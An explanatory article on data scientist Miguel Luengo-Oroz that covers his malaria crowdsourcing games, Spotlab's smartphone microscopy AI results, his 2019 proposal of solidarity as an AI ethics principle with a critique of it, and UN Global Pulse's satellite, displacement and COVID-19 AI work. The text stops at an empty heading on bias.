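# Miguel Luengo-Oroz on solidarity as an AI ethics principle and UN AI governance

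## Who is Miguel Luengo-Oroz, and how does the diagnosis work operate?

Miguel Luengo-Oroz is a Spanish data scientist. In a one-page letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, he argued that the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) lacked a principle of solidarity, which would require people to share the gains and burdens of AI justly and to assess its long-term effects before developing or deploying it. His view is of interest because he builds AI systems himself, so his own projects raise the question of who does the work and who gains from it. He worked first with unpaid volunteers who read medical images, and later with experts whose labels train a company's software.

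Luengo-Oroz earned a doctorate in biomedical engineering at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, where he analyzed biomedical images. He joined the United Nations in about 2011 as its first data scientist and was chief data scientist of UN Global Pulse from 2016 to 2022. The exact years come from two weak sources, his profiles at The Org, a company directory, and Thinking Heads, a speakers' agency. They are consistent with his Obama Foundation biography, which confirms the post and states that he spent more than a decade at the UN. The Org dates the founding of Spotlab, the diagnosis company he now runs, to 2018, so it overlapped with his UN post for some years.

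UN Global Pulse is the UN Secretary-General's innovation initiative on big data and AI. Its data scientists work in laboratories in New York, Jakarta and Kampala, according to UN Geneva's *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*. They use social media, mobile phone and postal data to help agencies such as the World Food Programme and UNAIDS answer questions about development. In the interview *Pathways to Impact*, Luengo-Oroz said the work also included writing guidelines for judging the possible harms of a data project.

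### MalariaSpot

The diagnosis work began with malaria. To find the parasite, a technician smears blood on a glass slide, stains it and searches it under a microscope. A thick smear holds many layers of cells, and the number of parasites in it indicates how severe the infection is. A thin smear holds a single layer and is used mainly to identify the species. Because parasites are tiny and may be few, ruling out malaria can take a technician 20 minutes per slide. Software of the time could not replace the technician because parasites vary in appearance and laboratories photograph them under different conditions.

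In *Crowdsourcing Malaria Parasite Quantification*, Luengo-Oroz, Arranz and Frean (2012) instead tried crowdsourcing, which means dividing a task among many volunteers and combining their answers. Their online game, MalariaSpot, showed the player a photograph of a thick smear and allowed one minute to click on every parasite. An icon marked each click as right or wrong, based on where experts had already located the parasites. A wrong click, for instance on a white blood cell, reduced the player's remaining time. Players who found every parasite went on to another image with heavier penalties, and for everyone else the game ended.

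The researchers then pooled the clicks in two steps. Software first grouped clicks that were closer together than the width of a typical parasite, so that clicks on different pixels of the same white blood cell counted as votes for one object. It then applied a quorum, including an object in the group's count only if at least X of Y games had tagged it.

Voting of this kind removes individual errors because correct clicks tend to fall on the same objects and mistakes on different ones. In an invented example, each player clicks on a given parasite with probability 0.7 and on a given speck of dirt with probability 0.1. Ten players with a quorum of four would accept the parasite about 98.9 per cent of the time and the speck about 1.3 per cent. These figures assume that players err independently. If a speck looks so much like a parasite that most players click on it, the group will wrongly accept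 it.

One object in the 2012 data seemed to be such a case. Players tagged it as often as they tagged real parasites, although the reference image did not include it. On inspection, it was a real parasite that the experts had overlooked.

The test used 28 images. In the month after the launch on 25 April 2012, more than 6,000 people in 95 countries played 12,105 games and made 270,207 clicks, of which 79 per cent hit a real parasite. Luengo-Oroz and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of games for each combination of group size and quorum, and scored each group by its rate of true detections minus its rate of false ones. Groups of seven games with a quorum of three scored 90 per cent, and groups of ten with a quorum of four scored 95. Reaching 99 per cent, which the researchers treat as the level of an expert microscopist, took 22 games from players of any experience, 13 from players who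 had completed one level, and four from players who had completed four levels.

They also fitted a formula to these results:

score = 1 − e^−(0.69 + 0.24g + 0.13gt)

Here g is the number of games and t is the number of levels completed, with each level giving roughly a minute of practice. For players without practice, the formula gives about 61 per cent for one game and 91 per cent for seven. Because g and t are multiplied together, a little training can replace many extra volunteers.

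Luengo-Oroz and colleagues acknowledged that the game counted parasites in blood that experts already knew to be infected, which is easier than diagnosis, and that the study did not cover very light infections, with as few as one parasite in 30 images. Players also learned from instant feedback, which the game could not give on a new patient's slide because there would be no reference image.

Besides counting parasites, a clinic needs to identify their species, because treatment depends on it. Infections with *Plasmodium vivax* and *Plasmodium ovale*, for example, can relapse unless the patient takes an additional drug. *Collaborative intelligence and gamification for on-line malaria species differentiation* (Linares, Postigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a second game, built by a team that included Luengo-Oroz, in which players matched an infected cell to reference pictures of up to five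 species. The team took 114 images from 20 thin smears whose species had been confirmed by genetic tests. Between April and July 2016, more than 25,000 people in 121 countries made 596,235 decisions, at about two seconds each, and 75 per cent were correct.

The researchers then simulated groups of players and took the most popular answer. With two species, 14 players were enough for 99.9 per cent accuracy, and with four species, 25 players reached 99 per cent. When *Plasmodium knowlesi* was added as a fifth species, accuracy stopped at 80 per cent however many players voted. Individual players recognised *P. knowlesi* only 45 per cent of the time and mistook it for *Plasmodium malariae* in 29 per cent of cases, a mistake trained microscopists also make. The ceiling suggests that the most popular answer was wrong for about a fifth of the images. The images were also favourable, because the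 team had left out mixed infections and badly stained samples and kept the parasites that looked most typical of their species.

### From volunteers to a trained model

In a field test in Mozambique, the team photographed a thick smear, sent the image to online volunteers and had the answer back in 15 minutes. That is reasonably fast, but the method requires a mobile connection and enough people willing to play at that moment. Linares and colleagues proposed having volunteers label images to train an AI model. Spotlab also used labelled images to train AI, but had experts label them.

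*Mobile microscopy and telemedicine platform assisted by deep learning* (Dacal, Bermejo-Peláez and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for diagnosing intestinal worms. A 3D-printed adapter holds a smartphone against the eyepiece of an ordinary microscope. The technician moves the slide as usual while an app takes photographs and uploads them to a web platform, where an expert draws a box around each worm egg. The 2019 letter proposes paying royalties to these experts. The boxed images are used to train a model. It can run on the platform, for a specialist to review remotely, or on the phone, where boxes appear around the eggs while the technician looks.

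The model is a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values that takes an image and proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Spotlab starts with a network already trained to find everyday objects in photographs. During further training, the network proposes boxes for an image that the expert has labelled, a formula measures how far they are from the expert's boxes, and the training software adjusts the values slightly to reduce the gap. After many thousands of these corrections, the network can mark eggs in images that no one has labelled. It may also have learned accidental features of one laboratory's stain or one patient's sample, so a fair test needs patients whose samples were not used in training.

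### Field results and company claims

Dacal and colleagues photographed 51 slides from 12 people in Kwale county, Kenya, six of whom had whipworm, and an expert marked 949 whipworm eggs. The team trained the model five times, each time testing it on one infected person whose slides were left out of training. Precision, the share of the model's detections that were real eggs, averaged 98.4 per cent. Recall, the share of real eggs that the model found, averaged 80.9 per cent and ranged from 66 to 94 per cent across patients. The sixth infected person's slides, which contained 603 of the eggs, were always used for training, so the averages are based on 346 eggs from five people. Dacal and colleagues name the small number of subjects as the main limitation.

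They also ran the model on ten slides from the six people without worms, where it marked 99 false eggs in 20,090 small image patches. They report this as a specificity above 99 per cent, but it amounts to about ten false eggs a slide, so a clinic that relied on the count alone would treat healthy people. In March 2026 another group reported precision of 85 to 96 per cent and recall of 79 to 92 per cent for its own worm-egg detector, in *An artificial intelligence-powered digital pathology platform to support large-scale deworming programs*. The group calls these results broadly consistent with earlier systems, including Spotlab's, but warns against direct comparison because the studies use different samples, lenses and scoring rules.

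Filariasis, a group of diseases caused by thread-like worms, was a harder problem for Spotlab because the safety of treatment depends on the species. Health programmes treat whole districts with ivermectin, which can severely harm people with a heavy load of one species, *Loa loa*. In *Edge Artificial Intelligence (AI) for real-time automatic quantification of filariasis*, Lin, Dacal and colleagues (2024) used samples from 115 people to develop two models, one to find worms at low magnification and one to identify the species at high magnification. Both run on a mid-range phone without an internet connection. In a laboratory pilot on 18 new samples, the first model reached 94.1 per cent precision and 91.9 per cent recall, and the second reached 95.5 per cent precision and 97.8 per cent recall.

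The species figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, because about nine in ten of the worms in that part of the pilot were *Loa loa*, on which the model did very well. For *Mansonella perstans* and *Brugia malayi*, precision was about 60 per cent, so about two in five of those identifications were false. Every sample came from one research centre in Madrid. Having the model's boxes already on the screen cut a junior analyst's time from 23.5 to 3.5 seconds an image, while the expert took 12 seconds with or without them. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the time savings will go mostly to places that lack experts.

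Gaunt and Crainey (2024), in *AI sees an end to filariasis*, called the system a potential game changer, though they noted the small data set, the missing species and the need for a 3D printer. They expect further training to fix the false identifications, but nobody has yet shown that it will. Their commentary is not entirely independent, because Gaunt is affiliated with the firm Solena Ag, which the journal also lists as the affiliation of the study's editor.

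Spotlab's newest field of work is Chagas disease, a parasitic infection of Latin America that can destroy the heart muscle. Lin, Solano and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence algorithm for real-time detection and counting of Trypanosoma cruzi parasites*, used 36 smears from nine patients in Cochabamba, Bolivia, and a public set of images from mice. The phone model reached 86 per cent precision and 87 per cent recall on human samples overall, but only 69 and 64 per cent on thick blood smears, the kind that malaria technicians search. The team split the data into training and test sets by slide, not by patient. All nine spinal fluid smears came from one person. Eight went into the training set and the ninth into the test set, where it held about seven in ten of the human parasites. The overall human figures are therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on a new patient.

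The same team tested the phone live on three new thin smears. Precision was 67.1 per cent, with about seven false alarms per sample, and recall was 96.4 per cent. The app saved an image only when the model flagged something or the user noticed a parasite the model had missed. Parasites that both missed were not counted, so true recall may be lower. The system looks usable as a first screen with a person checking each alarm, which is the use the team suggests.

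The other line of work is on blood cancers. In *Digital Microscopy Augmented by Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Bone Marrow Samples* (2024), Bermejo-Peláez, Rueda Charro and colleagues worked with Madrid hospitals to apply the approach to bone marrow. A related trial at the city's Hospital 12 de Octubre, registered with ISRCTN as *Can we use artificial intelligence tools for automatic analysis of bone marrow samples?*, had 94 patients in its first phase and 16 in its second, according to the results file there. The largest group had multiple myeloma and related disorders. Spotlab, the Spanish haematology society and the drug company GSK have since launched MedulAI to bring AI analysis of bone marrow to 14 Spanish hospitals. In an announcement at AseBio, the Spanish biotechnology association, the promoters say it will cut analysis times by "up to 80%", which leaves the typical saving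 unclear. In the filariasis pilot, one reader saved 85 per cent of the time and the other saved none.

The largest current project, MultiplexAI, aims to build one device that recognises several parasites. The European Union programme Global Health EDCTP3 is funding it with €5.0 million from June 2025 to November 2028, of which €1.97 million goes to Spotlab, according to the programme's page *AI detection of parasite infections*. Nine institutions take part, five of them African. ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute that coordinates the project, announced a system that "delivers expert-level results in real time" in *The MultiplexAI Project Aims to Transform Parasitic Disease Diagnosis with AI* (2025), where Luengo-Oroz spoke of turning millions of microscopes into a network of intelligent devices. Spotlab's own publications show only good detection of some parasites in small sets of samples,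 with a person at the microscope to catch the errors. The project will test whether the device matches established diagnosis in ordinary clinics in Nigeria, Mozambique, Ethiopia and Côte d'Ivoire. The partners also plan to study its cost-effectiveness and promise a "Global Access Plan" for underserved regions.

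## What does the solidarity principle ask for, and does the argument hold?

The MultiplexAI partners promise a "Global Access Plan" that would commit their project to sharing what it produces. Luengo-Oroz's 2019 letter, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, asked for a similar commitment from everyone who develops AI. The first part of his principle is to share gains and burdens, which is meant to keep AI from increasing inequality. The second is to assess long-term effects in advance.

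The published letter mostly lists measures. A preprint from the month before, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives more of the reasoning.

### Why trustworthy AI is not enough

Luengo-Oroz observed in the preprint that most ethical guidelines aimed at trustworthy AI, meaning AI that works as it should by being reliable, fair, explainable and accountable. He thought this insufficient, because a system can work as intended and still harm people. His examples were an accurate cancer prediction that leads an insurer to refuse cover, a system that automates the jobs of millions, a weapon that causes civilian deaths, and software with enough information about voters to manipulate them. He pointed out that nuclear technology can also be trustworthy and still require a non-proliferation treaty. He concluded that AI needs another principle.

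The insurance and jobs examples support this conclusion best. A more accurate or better explained cancer model would do nothing for the person who cannot get insurance. The weapons and voting examples show that reliability is not enough, but other principles in existing guidelines already covered them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines in *Artificial Intelligence*, on which Luengo-Oroz relies, and found calls to avoid harm in 60 and calls to protect freedom or autonomy in 34.

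In the preprint, Luengo-Oroz also warned that in the longer term AI could make whole groups of people "irrelevant" to the economy, a fear he took from the writer Yuval Noah Harari. With enough data on how people perform a task, a model could do it almost for free, and that might be too risky in winner-takes-all markets. This warning helps to explain why he appealed to solidarity and not to a better bargain between workers and employers, since people whose work nobody needs have little bargaining power.

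The published letter omits both the warning and the case against relying on trustworthiness, keeping only the phrase "Beyond trustworthy AI". As a result, the second part of the principle calls for assessing long-term implications without the purpose stated in the preprint, which was that no group should become irrelevant. The letter also omits "humanity-centric", Luengo-Oroz's term for judging AI by its effects on humanity as a whole, now and later, and not only on its individual users. He used the term again in *AI, Solidarity and the Future of Humanity*, an interview for the social entrepreneurs' network Ashoka.

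### How rare was solidarity in the guidelines?

Luengo-Oroz's main evidence is that only 6 of the 84 guidelines mentioned solidarity, although more than 30 per cent of the world's constitutions do. The first figure depends heavily on how Jobin and colleagues sorted the guidelines' wording. They counted only "solidarity", "social security" and "cohesion" under solidarity. They put "access and distribution", along with equality, equity and inclusion, under justice and fairness, which appeared in 68 guidelines. A guideline that called for sharing the gains of AI without using the word "solidarity" could therefore count towards justice.

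Their citations allow a rough correction. They cite nine documents for fair access to the benefits of AI or for attention to how those benefits are distributed. Three of these are also among the six solidarity documents, so the total is 12 documents out of 84, or one in seven, excluding vaguer calls for AI to benefit everyone. The idea was about twice as common as the letter suggests, but still unusual. In most of the guidelines, justice meant fairness and preventing bias.

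The comparison with constitutions is weaker because a constitution binds a state, which can tax and spend. Private companies issued 19 of the 84 documents, more than any other kind of organisation, and a company can reduce bias in its model but cannot run a welfare system. The absence of solidarity from such documents may be due as much to who wrote them as to a gap in ethics.

### Royalties

The letter's most concrete measure is a royalty. Anyone whose actions provide data to train an AI model would be paid each time someone uses the model. Doctors who taught a diagnostic system, for example, would be paid whenever it was used. Luengo-Oroz cites his own January 2019 article in *El País Retina* and translates its title as "The artificial intelligence owes you something". His proposal, as worded, would also cover MalariaSpot's volunteers if their clicks trained a model.

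In an invented example where this could work, each diagnosis by a model adds €0.10 to a royalty pool, so a million diagnoses raise €100,000. If 50 doctors labelled the training images and share the pool equally, each receives €2,000. In the full text of the Ashoka interview, which YouMeWe republished, Luengo-Oroz suggests also paying the patients who supplied the data. If 10,000 patients shared the pool equally with the doctors, each person would receive just under €10. If the same pool came from a text generator that had learned from a billion writers, each would receive €0.0001, less than the cost of sending the money. Paying each writer €10 would take 100 billion uses at €0.10.

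Royalties therefore suit models that a small, known group has trained. For a general text model, someone would also have to decide whether a novelist and the author of one forum post should receive the same share, and the letter contains no rule for this.

Payments for training data have since become common, but the best-known ones are not per use. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by book authors, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books before legal fees. This single payment per book does not grow as more people use Anthropic's models. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the settlement concerned only the company's downloading and keeping of pirated copies. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins had offered authors a deal that paid a fixed $5,000 per title for a three-year licence, half of it to the author.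 A licence that the Swedish music rights society Stim launched in September 2025 is closer to Luengo-Oroz's proposal, because AI companies pay partly through a share of their revenue. Songwriters then earn more as the service grows, even if nobody traces each output back to a song.

A deeper difficulty is that royalties reward contribution rather than need. They would pay a doctor in Madrid for labelling images but give nothing to a driver who supplied no data and lost a job to automation. This is a reasonable way to share the gains among those who helped to make them, but it does little for the people Luengo-Oroz worried about most in the preprint.

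### Taxes, open models and carbon

Taxes on robots or automation, which the letter mentions in one sentence, would reach those people better, because a government can spend the revenue on anyone. In the interview, Luengo-Oroz connects such taxes to the danger that AI will put many people out of work while a few corporations keep the gains. He gives no rate and does not say what counts as automation. A badly designed tax could fall on tools like Spotlab's, which do work that some clinics have no expert to do. A national tax collects money where companies book their profits, so it would not by itself help workers in other countries.

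Others have proposed public ownership on similar grounds. Sur's *La IA es un recurso publico deberias tener la mitad* ("AI is a public resource, you should have half of it") argues that AI rests on the books, songs, code and conversations of generations. If everyone contributed, nobody needs to calculate individual shares.

The letter's third measure is to release AI models as digital public goods, which anyone can use, for purposes such as agriculture and pandemic management. This conflicts with the first measure, because a free model earns no fees to pay the doctors who trained it. Either a funder would have to pay them at the start, or commercial users would have to pay a fee. Luengo-Oroz does not discuss the conflict, although a diagnosis company working in poor regions would face it early.

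He also proposed that a model's expected benefits should at least exceed its carbon footprint, and asked whether it was reasonable to emit tons of carbon dioxide to teach a machine to tell cats from dogs. Applying the test requires a common unit for benefit and harm. In another invented example, a model causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions, valued at €100 a tonne, and earns its owners €1 million. It passes, with €1 million of benefit against €100,000 of damage, even if the people harmed receive none of the money. The test would stop pure waste, but it compares totals and ignores who gains and who loses, which solidarity is supposed to address. In the interview he calls sustainability a core principle in its own right, and the test seems to fit better there.

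### Is solidarity more than fairness?

Critics can object that the principle is justice under another name. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) defines distributive justice as concerning how benefits, burdens and opportunities should be allocated among people, which is close to the first part of Luengo-Oroz's principle. *AI4People* (2018), a framework he cites, lists "preserving solidarity" under justice. The European Commission's expert group, in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, defined fairness to include an equal and just distribution of benefits and costs. By that definition, trustworthy AI already includes much of what he found missing.

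The best reply comes from cases where fairness and solidarity lead to different decisions. In *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics*, Brusseau (2021) follows Aristotle in defining fairness as treating equals equally and unequals in proportion to their differences. Brusseau defines solidarity as leaving nobody behind and giving the greatest advantage to those who have least.

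His main case is software that detects skin cancer in photographs. It works better on lighter skin, but skin cancer is also more common among people with lighter skin. Brusseau argues that the difference in performance is fair because it matches the difference in risk. Under solidarity, developers would concentrate on images of darker skin until the software worked comparably well for everyone, even if it found fewer cancers in total. In a second case, a Danish system analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, but it might work less well for people who spoke neither Danish nor another well-represented language. A patient's language makes no difference to the danger they are in, so the same correction follows from both principles.

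The third case is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its maker gave the same score to defendants with the same estimated risk, whatever their race. The news organisation ProPublica objected that Black defendants who would not have reoffended were more often classed as dangerous. Brusseau describes the maker's position as fairness and ProPublica's as solidarity, and sees no shared basis for choosing between them.

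These cases distinguish solidarity from fairness less clearly than they seem to. If we compare two patients who both have malignant lesions, they face the same threat, so fairness too would require the software to detect both lesions equally well. ProPublica wanted equal error rates, which many computer scientists treat as one definition of fairness. Brusseau accepts that people may call his idea of solidarity "social justice" or "equity". He shows that it differs from a narrow idea of fairness, but not that it differs from justice.

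The preprint's insurance example makes the difference plainer. Suppose one person in 100 will need treatment that costs €50,000. While nobody knows who it is, each person can pay €500 and all are covered. Once a model identifies the person, an insurer that charges by risk would charge them €50,000 and the other 99 nothing. Everyone then pays in proportion to risk, which fits Aristotle's formula, but the person who needs treatment is no longer protected. Solidarity is the reason to keep the common pool anyway. According to *AI4People*, only one of the documents it compares, from a European ethics advisory group, argued for defending solidarity in "systems of mutual assistance such as in social insurance and healthcare". Luengo-Oroz had found a gap here, and the published letter would have been stronger if it had included the example.

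Even so, his principle adds more to fairness, as most guidelines use the word, than to justice in the full sense. A separate name may still be useful, because developers who take "justice" to mean testing for bias will not ask who receives the profits.

Turning the principle into a design rule is harder. An engineer can test whether a model reveals private data, but solidarity is a relation among people and has no finished state that software could optimise for. The people involved may also change when other hospitals adopt one hospital's model. Solidarity works better as a perspective that designers bring to their decisions. They would ask which groups benefit and which are harmed, involve those groups in the design, and sometimes give up a benefit to the better-off to spare more vulnerable people from harm. How much to give up is a political decision that a design team has no mandate to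 make alone.

The word "solidarity" also has no settled meaning. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) starts from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and concludes that AI should assist workers without replacing them. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Solidarity* defines it as protecting vulnerable people and the environment from harm. Organisations could endorse solidarity in any of these senses without agreeing to pay anyone.

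### Who owes what, and who enforces it?

Luengo-Oroz rarely says in the letter who must act. He writes that people "will be paid" and that mechanisms will redistribute the gains, but does not specify whether the duty falls on developers, the companies that use their models, or states. He answers most directly in the Ashoka interview, where he describes three stages of change. First, citizens realise that companies take and sell their data without paying for it. Next, new businesses give something back to the people who helped create their AI and win customers by being the responsible choice, which pushes large companies to follow. Finally, this movement leads to regulation for each sector.

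The second stage has some precedent. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (2025) describes READ-COOP, the cooperative behind the text-recognition system Transkribus, and links open membership and democratic control to the usual principles of AI ethics. READ-COOP is an example of people sharing an AI system, though through shared infrastructure rather than royalties.

Evidence on what customers want is less encouraging. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems for medicine, lending or education. Each system came with four ethical principles, drawn at random from the 11 that Jobin and colleagues had identified, and each person made 11 choices. Privacy attracted people most and solidarity least, though solidarity was statistically level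 with sustainability. The differences were modest. The estimates imply that about 56 per cent of people would pick a system offering privacy over an otherwise identical one offering solidarity.

A business that relied on solidarity to attract customers would thus struggle, but the study does not show that people reject the principle. Participants saw each principle as a short phrase and chose a service for themselves, whereas solidarity mainly benefits others. Someone may vote for a tax that they would never pay voluntarily. The largest group in the study, 47 per cent of participants, had no clear preference except for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that these people leave ethics to regulators. If so, regulation should come before the responsible businesses.

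Luengo-Oroz may have moved in this direction himself. According to Ashoka's *Tech for Human Agency Principles*, he and four other Ashoka fellows met in Spain in June 2022 and identified policies that included taxing platforms for the polarization they cause and making "dirty" data centers too expensive to run. These measures at least make clear who would pay. For harms that cross borders, the letter proposes international cooperation, including help in global AI emergencies and bans on some uses of AI.

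### What later writers made of it

Later reviews contain no sign that solidarity has become a leading principle. Lee (2026), in *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, sorted 37 guidelines and studies from 2016 to 2025 into 17 principles. Solidarity ranks between 13th and 16th and is not among the five principles that Lee thinks need more emphasis. The 37 sources include the review by Jobin and colleagues and a later study that reuses its list, so the ranking does not cleanly measure guidelines. According to Lee, a 2020 review by Thilo Hagendorff grouped solidarity with inclusion and social cohesion and placed the group eighth of 22, so the result again depends on the grouping. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, also had solidarity on their starting list for coding 200 documents. None of the three reviews repeats the 2019 count with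 the same categories on newer guidelines, so it remains unknown whether guidelines now mention solidarity more often.

Those who cite Luengo-Oroz have mostly taken up his diagnosis. Carroll and colleagues cite the letter for the claim that AI guidelines neglect a fundamental value of peaceful societies. *AI, Surveillance, and Solidarity* (2025), a Good Faith Media opinion piece on liberation ethics, agrees that AI should not increase inequality and calls for historically marginalized communities to take part in designing it. The piece does not mention royalties or carbon accounting, but it repeats the warning that groups of people could become irrelevant and argues for a "humanity-centric ethics". Both ideas appear in the preprint but not in the published letter.

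## What did the humanitarian and COVID-19 work show about who benefits from AI?

While Luengo-Oroz was arguing for solidarity, his team at UN Global Pulse was building AI tools for aid agencies. The team had no product to sell, so who benefits depends more on whether the tools work for the people in greatest need than on who should receive royalties. He did all of this work with co-authors from Global Pulse, other UN bodies, universities and research institutes.

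### Mapping camps and floods

An aid agency that supplies a refugee settlement needs to know roughly how many people live there. Surveys on the ground are slow and sometimes dangerous, so analysts often count the shelters in satellite images. A settlement can have tens of thousands of shelters, and an experienced analyst may need several days to mark them all. A second analyst then checks the result.

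PulseSatellite, a web tool that Global Pulse developed with the UN satellite analysis programme UNOSAT, divides this work between an analyst and a neural network. Logar, Bullock and colleagues, including Luengo-Oroz, describe the process in *PulseSatellite* (2020). The analyst starts with either a general shelter detector or a model already adapted to conditions such as desert terrain. The model marks shelters on the new image, and the analyst corrects the marks on part of it. The tool retrains the model on these corrections and runs it again. When the results are good enough, the analyst exports the map, and the adapted model can serve as a starting point for the next camp.

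In one set of tests, retraining raised the "camp completion rate" from 77.3 to 94.7 per cent, with a final "user accuracy" of 94.4 per cent. Logar and colleagues do not define these terms. The first is presumably the share of real shelters that the tool marked, and the second usually means the share of marks that are real shelters. On that reading, in a camp of 10,000 shelters the first model would miss 2,270, while the retrained one would miss 530 and mark about 560 things that are not shelters. These two errors nearly cancel, so the total would be almost exactly right even though about one mark in 18 would be wrong. The total would be good enough for ordering food, but the individual marks would be less reliable for finding a particular family. The paper does not give the number of camps tested or the time that analysts saved.

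An earlier joint study, *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data* (Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues, 2018), used images of 12 settlements in South Sudan, Nigeria and Iraq, one of them on two dates, with 87,137 outlined structures. The researchers trained a model on all but one settlement and tested it on the one left out, as would happen with a new camp. Average precision, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector, had a mean of 0.75. The mean rose only to 0.78 when the model also trained on half of the new settlement. Khaldiyah in Iraq improved from 0.78 to 0.92, while Juba in South Sudan fell from 0.75 to 0.70. The measures differ from those of 2020, but the gain from retraining was so much smaller that the later tests may have used camps that suited the method.

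The model did worst where shelters stood closest together. In Wau, South Sudan, which had nearly 40,000 structures per square kilometre, it scored 0.39, or 0.47 after retraining. In K-18, an Iraqi camp with about 2,500 per square kilometre, it scored 0.93. A shelter three metres across is only six pixels wide in a typical image, and the model cannot separate shelters that touch. People in the most crowded camps therefore gain least from the software. They are still counted as long as agencies keep analysts who can count shelters by hand.

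Quinn and colleagues concluded that full automation was not yet practical for most humanitarian uses of satellite images. They recommended that software assist analysts, but if the model makes too many mistakes, correcting them takes longer than starting from scratch. False marks take more time to correct than missed shelters. They also warned that detailed images can expose vulnerable people, who have usually had no say in how others use the images. Six people traced the outlines used to train the model. Quinn and colleagues thanked them by name, but they could not receive royalties from a free tool.

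PulseSatellite also maps floods. Its model separates water from land in minutes, a task that takes an analyst several hours with the older method. Logar and colleagues report overall accuracy above 90 per cent on images from Bangladesh and Somalia, in line with manual methods. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the ground was under water, because if a flood covers a tenth of an image, a map that shows no flood is 90 per cent accurate.

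User corrections can also go to the wrong system. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response*, imagine a flood in which one team uses AI to map the flooding and another feeds that map into an AI route planner. A planner error sends an aid convoy to the wrong place, but the crew blames the map. The mapping team then retrains a good model on a false correction, so the planner receives a worse map next time. This could happen even if each system had passed its own safety assessment. The example is hypothetical, but it identifies a weakness in tools that learn from their users. Aylett-Bullock and Luengo-Oroz propose charting which systems feed which, making someone responsible for the whole network, and testing it as a whole.

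### Predicting where displaced people will go

Global Pulse also tried to forecast displacement, in support of Project Jetson, an initiative of the UN refugee agency UNHCR. In *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) predicted monthly arrivals in each of Somalia's 18 regions. They trained their models on past arrivals, reports of conflict, food prices, rainfall and river levels up to the end of 2018, and tested them on January 2019 to August 2020. For forecasts one month ahead, the best model's root mean square error, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was 6,288 people, compared with 6,437 for a simple average of all earlier months. For forecasts three months ahead, the simple average beat every model. All these errors were large, since the mean number of arrivals was only 3,255.

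The models generally predicted only part of a sudden surge, which is when an agency most needs a warning. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz defend machine learning by arguing that an average can never predict anything unusual. That justifies continuing the research but not yet relying on the forecasts, and they were still improving the models before any deployment. Observers count arrivals in person and cannot always enter areas of fighting, so a month with no recorded arrivals might have been quiet or too dangerous to observe. The researchers treated such months as missing, which removed 53 per cent of the record for the region of Sanaag and may have excluded some of the months in which the most people fled.

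### Which COVID-19 tools were ready?

In May 2020 Luengo-Oroz and co-authors from the World Health Organization (WHO), UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, published a comment on international cooperation over AI and COVID-19. It sorted the uses of AI into molecular, clinical and societal scales and found few tools ready for widespread use. Much of the evidence is in a longer joint review, *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19* (Bullock, Luccioni and colleagues, 2020), which concentrated on papers released between January and 10 April 2020.

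At the molecular scale, researchers used AI to predict the shapes of the virus's proteins and to search for drugs. One group searched a network of known links between drugs and proteins and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, which the WHO recommended for severe COVID-19 in January 2022. At the clinical scale, researchers used AI to read lung scans and predict which patients would become seriously ill. At the societal scale, they used it to forecast case numbers and track the spread of false information.

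Bullock and colleagues concluded that very few of these systems were mature enough to use. Most of the imaging papers relied on small, poorly balanced data sets and flawed tests, and included no plan for fitting the model into a hospital's work. Hospitals had, however, begun to use some certified commercial tools. In one of the more practical systems, which worked much like PulseSatellite, a model outlined infected areas of the lung and radiologists corrected the outlines. After 200 scans, the radiologists' time per scan had fallen from over 30 minutes to under five.

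The comment proposed that countries share data and trained models, adapt them to local conditions and design them for places with poor connectivity. In the review, Bullock and colleagues call AI models "a compact form of knowledge sharing". A hospital that could never collect thousands of scans could take a model trained elsewhere and adjust it with a few of its own, though this only helps if the shared model works. Such sharing is close to what solidarity requires, and Spotlab takes the same approach with its phone models, some of which run without a connection.

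Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, checked this for models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers released up to 3 October 2020, of which 61 were relevant and well enough documented to examine closely (62 in the version published in 2021). None of the 61 described a model of potential clinical use, and the reviewers judged 54 to be at high risk of bias. In 29 of the 37 papers on neural networks, the model had not been tested on data from an outside source. Some researchers had used scans of children as the healthy comparison, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

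DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined this kind of error in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from separate collections, and models learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease. They warned that even a test on outside data may miss the problem, because the same shortcut can work there. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) later compared models on data from several hospitals, and its results also contradicted the very high scores in many of the original papers.

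The 2020 verdict on readiness was therefore correct for imaging, and perhaps too mild. The same evidence complicates the call for open data. Roberts and colleagues found that about half of the 61 papers used public data sets. Anyone could contribute images to some of these, and there was no way to confirm that the patients had COVID-19. Open data let researchers everywhere take part, but it also spread the same faults from one model to another. Someone needs to check what goes into a shared data set, which costs money.

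### Where bias enters

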